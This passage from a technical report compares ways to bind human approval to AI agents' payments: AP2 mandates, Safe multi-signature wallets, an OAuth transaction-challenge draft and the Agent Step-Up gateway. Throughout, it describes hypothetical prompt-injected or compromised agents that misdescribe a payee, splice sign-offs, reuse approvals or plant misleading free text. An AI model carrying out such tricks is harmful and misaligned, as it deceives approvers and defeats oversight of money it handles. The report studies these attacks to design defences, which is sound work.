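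W3C published the current version as a Candidate Recommendation Draft on 2 July 2026. It needs two independent, compatible browser implementations to advance to the next stage, and Chrome has an implementation. The draft still gives 1 August 2023 as the earliest date for advancing, which suggests slow progress.

### Mandates for an agent that shops

With Secure Payment Confirmation, a person is at the browser when the payment happens. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, also covers purchases that an agent makes while the person is away. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Older descriptions of AP2 refer to "intent" and "cart" mandates, which are names from the launch version. The current version is 0.2, and development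 is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on passkeys.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an agent reads take over its behaviour. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The checks must run in ordinary code, and the person gives approval on a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model controls.

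A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what the agent may do. Two kinds matter, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they fit together. The merchant first signs a checkout, which lists the goods, prices and other terms. The *checkout mandate* authorises that purchase and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* authorises the payment and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and to the merchant's payment processor. It gives the amount, payee and payment method. Both mandates contain a hash of the same signed checkout:

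```
signed checkout    goods, prices, terms              hash = H
checkout mandate   signed checkout, H             -> merchant
payment mandate    H, payee, amount, card         -> wallet, processor
```

The payment side doesn't need to see what the person is buying. But if an attacker tries to use a payment mandate from one checkout for another, the hashes don't match. If Alder sold through AP2 and put the invoice number in its checkout, changing the invoice from March to April would change H, and the old mandates would no longer match.

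AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature scheme with fresh randomness, so that nobody can discover the purchase by hashing every likely basket and comparing the results with H. Signing the same basket twice therefore gives two different hashes. If the merchant signs a new checkout for every attempt, H works like an attempt identifier for the two mandates, and nobody can combine a checkout mandate from one attempt with a payment mandate from another. AP2 has no equivalent for when two people, such as the controller and the compliance officer, must both approve.

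When the person is present, they see the final checkout on the trusted surface and authorise both mandates there. The credential provider checks the payment mandate before releasing a payment token. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the latest version of the basket, and the processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout.

AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key, instead of the person's, after obtaining the person's consent. The merchant and wallet then have to trust that company to ask for consent properly and to prevent the agent from accessing the key. For an auditor, such a signature is evidence only of what the company certified, so it is weaker than one made with the person's own key.

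### Buying later under a standing instruction

A person who won't be present at checkout signs *open* mandates, which set limits on a future purchase. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for a specific checkout. In AP2's sample data, someone authorises the purchase of one pair of limited-edition trainers from one merchant for at most 200 dollars, and the authorisation expires after one hour. The agent then finds the trainers for 199 dollars.

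| Mandate | Signer | What it commits to | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | person or agent provider | acceptable goods, quantities and merchants | no earlier mandate |
| Open payment | person or agent provider | limits on amount, payee and payment method | open checkout mandate |
| Closed checkout | agent | one signed checkout | that checkout and the open checkout mandate |
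| Closed payment | agent | exact amount, payee and payment method | the same checkout and the open payment mandate |

The references are hashes, so changing an earlier document breaks the link. Each open mandate also includes the agent's public key, so a thief can't use a stolen mandate without the matching private key. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed versions of the mandates meant for them and check the purchase against every limit in them. They must treat any limit they don't recognise as failed, and can then ask the person to come back and confirm the final purchase.

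The person's approval in this case covers any purchase within the limits rather than one exact action, and the agent chooses which purchase to make. A prompt injection could lead the agent to choose poorly, such as by buying the most expensive pair allowed, but checks on the limits would still reject a 500-dollar pair or a different merchant.

### Who must notice a second use

Suppose an attacker gets the agent to buy two pairs of trainers with the same open mandates. The agent creates two checkouts and signs a pair of closed mandates for each. Each purchase costs 199 dollars, comes from the right merchant and meets every limit. The second purchase is wrong only because the first has already happened, so somebody has to keep a record of the first.

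AP2 requires the shopping agent's own software not to present an open mandate again until it has received a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Because a compromised language model might ignore this rule, AP2 also requires that the receipts be protected from tampering by the model. It suggests using ordinary code to control access to the agent's signing key, so that the code can refuse to sign a second purchase. Credential providers, payment networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates or cancel earlier payment tokens, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

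This is weaker than Article 4, which makes the bank responsible for accepting a code only once. If the agent's provider makes a mistake in its software, an AP2 merchant and wallet can follow all their mandatory checks and still let both purchases through. A company that uses AP2 for its own payments would be safer if it made the wallet's optional check compulsory.

Some open mandates allow repeated use, such as one purchase a month with a total budget of 1,000 dollars. To apply those limits, the credential provider has to record the agent's purchases and add up their cost. AP2 doesn't specify how two providers would share that total, so an agent with a card from each might spend 1,000 dollars on each card.

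## Multi-signature wallets: several signatures on one numbered transaction

Uses are hard to count in AP2 because several companies each keep their own records. A *multi-signature wallet* keeps a single record on the same blockchain as the money, and pays only when enough people have signed the same transaction. Safe is a widely used multi-signature wallet on Ethereum, a public database that many computers maintain together and that stores both balances and programs called smart contracts. By Safe's own count, its wallets hold more than 65 billion dollars in assets.

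Each Safe wallet is a smart contract. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation's documentation explains that the wallet has no private key, so the contract's own code must check whether a transaction may go ahead. The contract is therefore the executor. It holds the money, checks the signatures and pays. Anyone may submit a transaction with its signatures, so an AI agent could prepare the Alder payment, collect the sign-offs and send everything to the contract without holding a credential that moves money.

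Ethereum runs calls to a contract one at a time, and each call either completes or leaves no change. If a check fails partway through, the call *reverts*, meaning Ethereum undoes all its changes and only the network fee is lost. This gives the same protection against double use as the atomic update described earlier.

### What each owner signs

The people who control a Safe are its *owners*, and each signs a hash of the transaction. George and Meissner, in *Safe*, the contract's source code, include ten fields in that hash. If the company held its money in a euro token, the Alder payment might look like this:

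| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| to | the token's contract | which contract to call |
| value | 0 | amount of Ethereum's own currency to send |
| data | transfer 48,000 to ALDER-01 | instruction to the token's contract |
| operation | 0 | an ordinary call |
| five fee fields | all 0 | who refunds the network fee, and how |
| nonce | 41 | this transaction's number |

A token is a contract with its own list of balances, so the wallet pays Alder by sending that contract an instruction. The "to" field holds the token contract's address, and the "data" field holds the payee and amount. An "operation" value of 1 would run another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own, which Safe describes as dangerous in its guidance. The nonce in a Safe is a sequence number that goes up by one with each transaction. None of the ten fields holds an invoice number or an expiry date.

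The hash also identifies the wallet. Its format comes from Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, an Ethereum standard for signing structured data. In outline, the calculation is:

```
domain      = hash(chain id, wallet address)
transaction = hash(to, value, hash(data), operation, fee fields, 41)
signed hash = hash(fixed prefix, domain, transaction)
```

The first line is the *domain separator*. Suppose the company has a second Safe with the same owners on another blockchain, and its next transaction is also number 41. Without the domain separator, anyone could take the signatures for the Alder payment and use them on the second wallet. The separator includes the chain's identifier and the wallet's address, so the two wallets compute different hashes. The contract reads both values itself when it checks the signatures, so whoever submits the transaction can't supply false ones.

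EIP-712 also defines the canonical form. Every value takes up 32 bytes, in a fixed order, so spacing and field order can't vary. The first two hashes each begin with a hash of the field names and types, which this outline leaves out. As Bloemen and colleagues explain, the names are included because types alone wouldn't distinguish the transfer functions of two common kinds of Ethereum token. Both functions have the same name and input types, but the number means an amount in one and the identifier of a single item in the other.

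The standard explicitly leaves replay protection to each application. In Safe, the sequence number provides it.

### How the contract checks the signatures

When someone submits the Alder payment, the contract works through these steps:

1. It computes the hash from the submitted fields and the number in its own storage, which is 41. The caller has no way to supply a different number.
2. It raises the stored number to 42.
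3. It looks up the *threshold*, the number of owners who must approve, and takes that many signatures from the submitted list.
4. For each signature, it finds the signer's address and checks that the address belongs to a current owner and is higher than the previous signer's address.
5. If the owners have installed a *guard*, an extra contract with rules of its own, it runs the guard's check.
6. It sends the instruction to the token's contract.

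Raising the number before checking any signatures is safe because a failed check reverts the whole call, and the number goes back to 41.

Ethereum signatures make changes to a payment easy to detect. The contract can work out the signer's address from the signature and the payment's hash. If someone alters even one field, the hash changes and the calculation produces an unrelated address. That address doesn't belong to an owner, so the call reverts.

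Step 4 requires each address to be higher than the last, which stops one owner from counting twice because a repeated address would break the order. Addresses are numbers, so whoever submits the signatures can sort them by address. Checking only for repeated signatures would not be enough. George and Meissner note that every signature of this type has a second valid form, so a contract that compared only signatures could count the controller twice.

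An owner can also approve without a signature, either by recording the approval in the contract beforehand or by submitting the transaction. If the company set the wallet's threshold at two and made its AI agent an owner, the agent's submission would count as one approval, and only one person would need to approve the payment. An agent that prepares payments should therefore not be an owner.

The threshold counts owners, whatever their roles. If the owners are the controller, the compliance officer and the treasurer, any two can pay Alder, including the controller and treasurer without compliance. The company could remove the treasurer as an owner so that the controller and compliance officer must both sign, but then one lost key would lock the money in the wallet. Owners can also enable *modules*, contracts that move money without owner signatures. A company that relies on two sign-offs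 has to check every module as carefully as it checks the owners.

Step 6 can also fail, for example if the wallet holds less than 48,000 euros. Because the fee fields are 0 here, the whole call then reverts, so the number stays at 41 and the signatures remain valid for another try. A crash can't use up the approvals and leave Alder unpaid either, because the same call updates the number and transfers the tokens. This protection depends on the money being on the blockchain. If the contract instead sent a payment instruction to an ordinary bank, the payment could still fail after the contract had used up the signatures.

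With some other fee settings, the contract catches the failure and keeps the new number, so the approvals are used up and nobody gets paid. Safe describes an attempt to send 1,000 units of the token DAI from a wallet that held about 2. Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum transactions, reported "Success" because the outer call had completed, while Safe reported "Failed". If Alder's payment failed this way, an agent that checked only the outer status would mark the invoice as paid.

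### Two proposals for number 41

Suppose the owners are the controller, compliance officer and treasurer, and the threshold is two. A proposal to pay Alder's usual account already exists when Alder writes that it has moved to a new one. The agent prepares a second proposal under the same number.

| | Proposal A: pay ALDER-01 | Proposal B: pay ALDER-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 41 | 41 |
| Controller | signed | no signature |
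| Compliance officer | no signature | signed |
| Treasurer | signed | signed |

Each proposal has enough signatures to run. If the agent submits B first, the contract computes B's hash with the number 41, finds two owners' signatures on it, pays ALDER-02 and then stores 42.

Someone then submits A with its two signatures. The contract computes A's hash with 42, the number in its storage. The controller and treasurer signed a hash containing 41, so the contract recovers unrelated addresses from their signatures and the call reverts. Safe's *Why are transactions with the same nonce conflicting with each other?* states that only one of the two transactions can succeed, and that its success invalidates the other.

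If A had arrived first, the money would have gone to the old account and B could no longer have run. The number guarantees that at most one of the proposals runs, but it may not be the one the owners now prefer.

The controller's signature on A also could not be combined with the compliance officer's on B, because the accounts and hashes differ. The two attempts described at the start of the report are a harder case, because the payment is identical in both.

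### A refusal doesn't use up the number

Suppose attempt 1 used number 41. The contract only counts signatures in favour, so it cannot record the compliance officer's refusal. No transaction has run, so the next number is still 41, and the agent uses it again for attempt 2. All ten fields match those of attempt 1, so the hash is the same. Once the compliance officer signs, the agent can add the controller's signature from attempt 1, and the contract pays.

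So Safe prevents splicing only if somebody uses up number 41 before attempt 2 begins. Safe's *Reject and Delete Transactions* describes two ways to do this: run a different transaction under that number, or run an empty one that only advances it. Both cost a network fee and need the full threshold of signatures, so the compliance officer can't close attempt 1 alone. Once number 41 is used up, attempt 2 gets number 42, which the controller hasn't signed. EMILIA receipts, a system designed for this problem, use a random attempt identifier instead, so nobody has to use up a number first.

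The person who proposed a transaction can delete it from Safe's online queue, but deleting it doesn't cancel its signatures. Safe warns that in a wallet with two owners who must both sign, one owner might sign a proposal and then delete it after the other has saved a copy. The second owner can then add a signature and execute the transaction. If a proposal has all its signatures, anyone can copy it, because the queue is public.

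The contract doesn't delete signatures either. An owner who has recorded an approval in the contract can't withdraw it, because George and Meissner's code has no function to clear one. Old sign-offs stay valid, even for months, until the contract moves past their transaction number, because the transaction has no expiry date. The contract does check that each signer is still an owner, so removing a controller who has left the company cancels that controller's unused signatures. It doesn't check whether the company has since blocked Alder, unless a guard does so.

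### Payments have to wait in line

According to Safe's *Transaction queue*, a Safe can run only the transaction with the next number, and later ones wait even if they have all their signatures. Suppose the Alder payment is number 41 and needs a signature from a controller who is on holiday. Payroll, at number 42, has to wait even though it is fully signed. The other owners can put payroll under number 41 instead, but they have to sign it again because the number is part of the hash. The Alder payment then needs a new number and new signatures.

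Keeping track of transaction numbers is harder when people use more than one tool. On the forum of OpenZeppelin, a company that makes tools for smart contracts, SandmanFinance asked for help with a proposal blocked by an earlier transaction. That transaction didn't appear in OpenZeppelin's Defender tool because nobody was managing it there. In *How to archive an invalid proposal?*, Omega had several proposals that could no longer run because someone had executed a transaction with the same number outside Defender. An agent that proposes payments needs to see the contract's current number and every pending proposal, including those from other tools.

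A company can reduce the waiting by using separate wallets, perhaps one for suppliers and one for payroll. The domain separator stops a signature made for one wallet from working in another.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in digital assets from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI confirmed the loss and attributed it to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit kept the assets in a Safe wallet that required at least three signers. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the signers approved a transaction that differed from the one shown on their screens.

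According to the Safe team's statement (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025), an outside forensic review found no weakness in the wallet's contracts. The signatures came from real owners and matched the transaction that ran. A contract can verify a signature but not whether the signer understood the transaction. Extra signers wouldn't have helped much if they had all relied on the same misleading display.

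### Making the transaction readable

One remedy is for each owner to check the transaction somewhere else before signing. Safe tells owners to compare the fields in its web interface with those on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the private key and has its own screen. Safe's rule is "If you can't verify it, don't sign it." *Multisig SOP*, a written procedure for people who operate these wallets, tells signers to calculate the transaction's hashes with a separate tool and check that they match those on the hardware wallet.

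This check works if people do it properly. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) estimates that a rigorous check across several devices takes several minutes per transaction and argues that this is unrealistic for ordinary users. A controller with thirty invoices to approve would probably start skipping the check. Matching hashes also don't help a controller who can't tell what the "data" field means.

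EIP-712, which was meant to make signing requests readable, lets a wallet label each field, but the values can still be hard to understand. In an example from Trail of Bits, a person swapping tokens sees a minimum return of 800000000, which means 800 USDC, a dollar token. A newer standard, ERC-7730, adds a *descriptor*, a small file that specifies how the wallet should present each of a contract's functions. The wallet can then show "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC". For Alder, it could show a transfer of 48,000 euro tokens to ALDER-01. Agent Step-Up also creates the approval screen from the action being signed.

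An Ethereum working group launched this approach on 12 May 2026 as an open standard called Clear Signing (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*). Anyone can submit a descriptor, and a companion standard, ERC-8176, lets independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy. Each wallet decides which reviewers to trust, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*. The descriptors are stored outside the blockchain, so they can cover contracts that already exist.

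The research firm Four Pillars points out that coverage depends on voluntary participation and that the standard doesn't guarantee safety. Someone has to write a descriptor for each contract, and a wrong one could mislead every signer who relies on it. If the controller and compliance officer use wallets that trust different reviewers, they might see different descriptions of the same transaction. Even an accurate description doesn't show whether ALDER-01 belongs to Alder.

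Safe's Copilot tool also adds automated checks. It simulates a transaction before anyone signs and warns about unfamiliar recipients or changes to the wallet's owners. The tool relies on outside data providers, its warnings don't help if the owners ignore them, and Safe says no tool can guarantee absolute safety.

Guardian, which Safe (2025) introduced in November 2025 with the security firm Hypernative, can block a transaction even after enough owners have signed it. It installs a guard in the wallet, and the company using the wallet sets rules such as a maximum transfer or a list of approved payees. A list of approved payees would stop a transfer to an unknown account even if both approvers had misread the screen, but a payment within the limit to the wrong approved supplier would still go through. The company sets the rules in Hypernative's dashboard, so it also has to control who can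 change them. According to Safe, removing the guard takes a signed transaction and a 24-hour delay, which gives owners who signed the removal by mistake a day to notice.

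## OAuth transaction challenges: the service describes the action

A Safe wallet checks its owners' signatures but relies on other software to show them what they are signing. In a proposed extension to OAuth, the service that will perform an action writes and signs the description of it. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use an online service on someone's behalf without knowing their password. An *authorization server* issues the program an *access token*, a credential the program sends with each request to show what it may do.

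That permission usually covers a whole kind of operation. In *Who Approved This Request?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a refund of up to $50 on one order. The agent presents a valid token with the permission "payments:write", and the service refunds $5,000 on a different order. The token allowed the agent to use the refund service, but nobody had approved that refund.

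OAuth calls such permission labels *scopes*. An extension called *Rich Authorization Requests* (RAR) adds a field, `authorization_details`, that describes a permission in JSON. A draft of RAR from the IETF (2022), the internet standards body that publishes OAuth, gives the example of transferring 45 euros to Merchant A. In an ordinary RAR request, the program requesting the permission fills in the details, so they can't be trusted if that program is a compromised agent.

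*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) uses the same field but has the service fill it in. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that its authors can change at any time and that expires after at most six months. The first numbered version dates from June 2026 and expires on 27 December. It is an individual proposal, although the IETF (2026) lists slides about it for the OAuth working group's July meeting. In *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, DeCock (2026), who follows these standards for the software company Duende, calls the proposal an early draft and cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the same group.

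### The Alder payment in ten steps

The company's payment service is the executor, and the draft calls it the *protected resource*. The draft's *client* is an application, such as the accounts department's own app, that connects the agent to the authorization server. Suppose for now that only the controller has to approve the 48,000-euro payment.

1. The agent asks the payment service to pay Alder, using its ordinary access token.
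2. The service decides that this payment needs specific approval.
3. It refuses the request and returns a signed *challenge* that describes the payment.
4. The agent passes the challenge to the client unchanged.
5. The client checks the challenge and sends it to the authorization server.
6. The server checks it too, works out who must approve, and asks the controller.
7. The controller agrees, and the server issues the client a new access token that describes the approved payment.
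8. The client gives this token to the agent.
9. The agent repeats its request with the new token.
10. The service checks the token and pays.

Step 6 may take hours. Meanwhile, the client uses an identifier for the pending request to poll for the result, by default no more than once every five seconds. The identifier shows only that the server has accepted the challenge for processing. If the controller refuses, the client gets an error and no token.

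A service may send a challenge only if the agent has announced that it can handle one or the service already knows that the client supports the mechanism. An agent shouldn't be able to avoid approval by leaving out the announcement, so the service must still refuse the payment, but without sending a challenge.

### What the challenge contains

The challenge is a JSON Web Token, a signed set of named values called *claims*. For Alder, the claims might be:

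```json
{
  "iss": "https://payments.example",
  "aud": "https://approvals.example",
  "iat": 1791331200,
  "exp": 1791417600,
  "jti": "challenge-7c1e",
  "txn": "97c2f0b4-random-value",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "48000.00"},
    "creditorName": "Alder Ltd",
    "creditorAccount": "ALDER-01"
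  }],
  "reason": "Payments of this size need approval.",
  "act": {"sub": "accounts-agent"}
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the payment service. The new access token must normally name that service as its audience, so the token won't work at any other payment service.

The challenge has its own audience, `aud`, which is the authorization server that should handle it. The payment service chooses this server and accepts a token only from it, so an agent gains nothing by taking the challenge to a more lenient server.

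The challenge here expires (`exp`) a day after it is issued (`iat`). Rosomakho and colleagues allow five minutes in their example, which would probably be too short for a travelling controller, because the server has to check the expiry before it accepts a challenge or issues a token. The new access token has its own lifetime, two minutes in their example, which starts only after the approval.

The transaction identifier, `txn`, links the token to the challenge, since both must contain the same value. The service must not use that value for another transaction while the challenge or any token issued for it is still valid. The `jti` claim identifies only the challenge document.

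The structured description is in `authorization_details`. Rosomakho and colleagues' example identifies the payee only by name, so the account could still be changed, as under the EU's payment rules. The Alder version adds the account to prevent this. It needs no action digest because the service's signature covers the full description.

The optional actor claim, `act`, identifies the agent that made the request. If it is present, the authorization server must take it into account and tie the token to the same agent. This makes it harder for one agent to use an approval that another obtained.

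### Why the service writes the description

Suppose an attacker controls the agent. The agent asks the payment service to pay ALDER-02 but tells the client that this is the usual payment to ALDER-01. If the agent wrote the approval request, the controller would see "ALDER-01" and approve it. Instead, the service builds the description from the request it received, so the challenge contains ALDER-02. If the agent edits the challenge, the signature check fails. The client and the server must not rely on the agent's description of the payment for anything they display or decide.

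DeCock contrasts this with current agent systems, where "human approval" often means the agent asks a question locally and the service can't verify the answer. With a challenge, the service also decides which operations need approval, so the agent can't skip the question.

The controller still has to notice that ALDER-02 is the wrong account. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that the server show approvers enough information to understand the operation. Free text is another risk. If the service copies a payment reference from the agent's request into the challenge, the agent can write "account change confirmed by phone" in that field, and the service will sign it. A well-designed approval screen would label such text as coming from the requester.

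### Matching the second request to the challenge

When the agent returns with the token, the service must check that:

- the token came from the server named in the challenge
- the token is for this service and has not expired
- its transaction identifier is the one in the challenge
- its details authorise the requested operation and are consistent with the details in the challenge
- any required information about the requester is present and matches.

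The server may approve less than the challenge specifies, but never more. If the server approves only 40,000 euros, the service must refuse a second request for 48,000. The service must read the approved details from the token itself, because the copy the server sends alongside the token is only for the client's information.

The programmer has to work out much of what "consistent" means. In Rosomakho and colleagues' example, the token's details have fields called `instructedAmount` and `creditorName`, while the payment request has `amount` and `recipient`. The service can't compare the two texts directly, so it needs code that maps the fields in one to those in the other.

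A field that appears in the request but not in the challenge's details can change between the two requests. If the challenge leaves out the invoice number, the switch from Alder's March invoice to the April one works here too. The draft lets later specifications add claims that tie a challenge to the original request, and a digest of the whole request would prevent such switches. Until such a specification exists, the service can store the first request and compare the second one with it.

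### Using the token twice

Rosomakho and colleagues write that a service "SHOULD" accept the token only once if the operation is high impact or if repeating it would have a further effect, such as a second payment to Alder. In IETF documents, "SHOULD" is a recommendation that allows exceptions for good reason. A service that requires single use "MUST" keep enough of a record to detect a repeated token or transaction identifier. The EU's payment rules, by contrast, make single use compulsory.

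Recording the transaction identifier is safer than recording the token. The draft doesn't require the authorization server to check whether it has seen a challenge before, so a client might submit the Alder challenge twice and receive two tokens with different text but the same identifier. A service that recorded only the first token's text would accept the second and pay again.

The draft doesn't specify how to record that a token has been used, so the service's designer has to add a shared record and an atomic update. The draft also recommends that high-impact tokens work only with a key that the rightful sender holds. This stops a thief from using a copied token, but the agent can still send the token twice.

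If the connection drops after the payment, the agent may find its token already used and start a new attempt. The controller may then approve the same invoice again. The transaction identifier can serve as an idempotency key if the service stores the result under it and returns that result when the same request arrives again.

### From transaction tokens to access tokens

In the version of 3 May 2026, when Rosomakho (2026) was the sole author, the authorization server issued a *transaction token* instead of an access token. *Transaction Tokens*, a working-group draft (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), defines this as a short-lived signed token that carries a user's or program's identity and the fixed details of a request through a chain of internal services. In its example, the details are an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, and every service that handles the order can check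 them.

A transaction token is valid only within one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security controls, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid using it as an access token. An approval may have to leave that domain, for example to go from a company's authorization server to its bank. Rosomakho and colleagues say they made the change so that the existing ways of checking and protecting access tokens apply without modification.

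A company can still use transaction challenges and transaction tokens together. After accepting the approval, the payment service could exchange the access token for a transaction token that accompanies the payment through its fraud check and ledger. Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that transaction tokens do not resist replay. Each internal service can store the token identifiers it has seen and refuse repeats, but they note that this may not be feasible when copies of a service don't share records.

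### Several approvers, one token

Company policy requires the compliance officer's sign-off as well as the controller's. The draft leaves the choice of approver to the authorization server's policy and allows for an organisational approval workflow, so the server can ask both people and wait until both agree. The payment service then receives a single token, which doesn't have to include who the approvers were or how many there were, so the service has to trust the server on both points.

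Attempts 1 and 2 each begin with a new request to the payment service, so each gets its own transaction identifier, and a token from one fails in the other. The transaction identifier could also serve as the attempt identifier for the sign-offs, but only if the authorization server records each sign-off under it, which the draft doesn't require. Without those records, the server could itself splice the two attempts, and the resulting token would pass every check at the payment service.

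After the compliance officer refuses in attempt 1, the client could submit the same challenge again before it expires and possibly get a different answer. The draft has no rule against this, so the server should close the transaction identifier as soon as anyone refuses.

The payment service could try to enforce the two-person rule itself by adding a claim that lists the required roles. The draft permits extra claims, but the authorization server must ignore any it doesn't understand unless its local policy requires otherwise. A server that didn't recognise the list could request approval from only the controller and still issue a valid token. AP2 is safer because it treats an unrecognised limit as failed. The service and the server would have to agree on the extra claim in advance, and the service would have to check for a matching claim in the token.

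Trusting the server may be reasonable when one company runs both systems. A bank that accepts tokens from a customer's server takes a larger risk, since anyone who steals that server's signing key can forge both the controller's and the compliance officer's approvals. An auditor could verify the server's signature on the token but not the controller's, whereas EMILIA receipts provide portable proof of each person's signature. *Evidence Challenge* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a separate way for a service to request such evidence. Supplying it doesn't satisfy an OAuth requirement or consume the OAuth transaction, so a service that uses both has to track them separately.

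## Agent Step-Up: one person signs the exact tool call

With Agent Step-Up, the controller's own key signs the exact action, whereas the OAuth proposal relies on the authorization server to confirm that the controller agreed to the action the payment service described. Agent Step-Up is a *gateway*, a program on a separate computer between an AI agent and the services the agent uses. Kodathala and colleagues at the company Sports Vision AI present it in a preprint of October 2026. They claim no new cryptography, and built the gateway as a reference defence for measuring other approval designs.

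Their starting point is two-factor login. A code on a phone protects an account because someone who has stolen the password doesn't also have the phone. By the same reasoning, an approval protects an agent's action only under two conditions:

- An attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval.
- The approval commits to exactly the action that executes.

A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition because whoever controls the agent can also write in the chat. A passkey stored on the agent's computer fails it too. Approval of a whole session fails the second condition because it doesn't single out any payment. That condition comes from EU payment law, which requires a code tied to one amount and one payee.

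Kodathala and colleagues turn this test into seven properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer or reuse the approval from any place it controls. |
| Effect binding | The action that runs has the digest that the approver signed. |
| Single use | Each approval has a nonce and an expiry, and causes at most one execution. |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted software writes the approval screen from the action itself, and two different actions never look the same. |
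| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the approver's public key can check the signature. |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the approver agreed to, within its limits. |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get an approval by asking again and again. |

A system with all seven can still pay a fraudulent invoice if the controller sees an accurate description of the invoice on the screen and approves it anyway.

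### The Alder payment through the gateway

Agent Step-Up takes one person's approval per call, so suppose again that only the controller has to approve the 48,000 euros for Alder.

1. The agent sends the gateway a call to the payment tool. It may add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway converts the call into a *descriptor*, a complete structured description of the action, and computes the digest of its canonical form.
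3. The gateway's policy can allow the call, refuse it or require approval. Here it requires approval.
4. The gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent nothing but an identifier for the pending approval.
5. The controller opens the approval page on a phone. The page comes straight from the gateway and shows a card generated from the descriptor.
6. The controller agrees, and the phone's passkey signs a challenge that includes the digest.
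7. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
8. The agent sends the identifier back. The gateway atomically changes the approval from "approved" to "consumed" and executes the stored descriptor.

The agent doesn't have to send the payment details again in step 8. If it does, and the digest of those details differs from the approved one, the gateway returns an error and pays nothing. The gateway consumes the approval before it pays, so the payment goes out at most once.

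The descriptor contains the tool, the kind of effect (here a payment), every argument with its type, and every recipient or account. It also contains the user, the agent, the session, and the times of issue and expiry. The gateway standardizes the arguments before hashing them, for example by writing file paths in full and email addresses in lower case. Each tool has a fixed list of arguments, and the gateway refuses any call with an argument not on it. If a tool has no list, the gateway always requests approval and shows on the card that the list is missing.

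The passkey signs a challenge that the gateway computes like this:

```
challenge = SHA-256 of the canonical form of
  {
    "tag": "ASU-APPROVAL-v2",
    "digest": digest of the descriptor,
    "approval_id": identifier of this approval,
    "nonce": random value,
    "grant_digest": null
  }
```

ASU stands for Agent Step-Up. The field names keep the values apart. If the gateway joined the values without them, an identifier of 12 followed by a nonce of 3 would give the same text as an identifier of 1 followed by a nonce of 23.

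An auditor can check the receipt offline with the controller's public key. The gateway takes about 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needs approval and another 3.4 to verify the passkey's signature, not counting network delays or the time the controller spends reading.

If a company prefers to let another service make the payment, the gateway issues a short-lived signed token containing the digest. The service then has to check the token and keep its own record of used tokens.

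### A card generated from the action

The controller sees the action only on the approval page. Suppose the agent proposes paying ALDER-02 but describes this as the usual payment. A simplified card might look like this:

```
PAY 48000.00 EUR to "ALDER-02"            [payment.release]

Risk notes
  First payment to "ALDER-02"

Arguments (names chosen by the agent)
  arg.account:   "ALDER-02"     [type: account]
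  arg.amount:    "48000.00"     [type: amount]
  arg.currency:  "EUR"          [type: currency]
  arg.payee:     "Alder Ltd"    [type: text]

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED: may be false)
  Usual monthly payment to Alder.
```

The title lists every recipient and account. Values appear in quotation marks with their types, so numbers and text never look alike. The names the agent chose for its arguments appear in a separate section, where the controller can't mistake them for the gateway's labels. The agent's explanation stays collapsed until the controller opens it. An automated test in the gateway's code checks that different digests produce different cards.

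The controller still has to recognise the wrong account, but the risk note helps.

### Permission for several similar payments

A controller who expects more invoices from Alder can tick "allow similar" on the card to create a *grant*, a standing permission for further calls. The gateway builds the grant from the approved descriptor and puts the grant's digest in the challenge's `grant_digest` field, so the controller signs the payment and the grant together.

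A grant fixes every argument at its approved value unless it explicitly lets that argument vary. Only amounts and free text can vary, up to a maximum amount or length, so recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. For example, the controller might allow three payments to ALDER-01 of at most 48,000 euros each and 100,000 euros in total. The grant expires, and it works for only one tool in one session.

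A grant avoids AP2's problem of separate records because one gateway keeps the count. But if the grant doesn't restrict the payment reference, the gateway won't stop the agent from paying for goods that haven't arrived.

The gateway also limits a user's total activity. By default, it requires a new approval after five actions that change something, or 200 dollars of spending, within ten minutes, and a grant cannot replace that approval. A payment of 48,000 euros is far above the spending limit, so a company would have to raise the limit before a grant could cover Alder's invoices.

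### Two similar designs: SUDP and ADR 0030

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe a protocol for agents that need to use a secret, such as the key to a payment account, without ever holding it. (They use the letters ASU too, for "Agent Secret Use", the problem they set out to solve.) Their executor is the *custodian*, which stores the secret. The approver signs this value:

```
hash(label, freshness token, hash(operation))
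```

The operation includes the action, its target and limits, who may carry it out, the expiry time and the number of permitted uses. The custodian issues the freshness token, a kind of nonce that lasts minutes, and discards it at the first attempt to use it, even if a later check fails.

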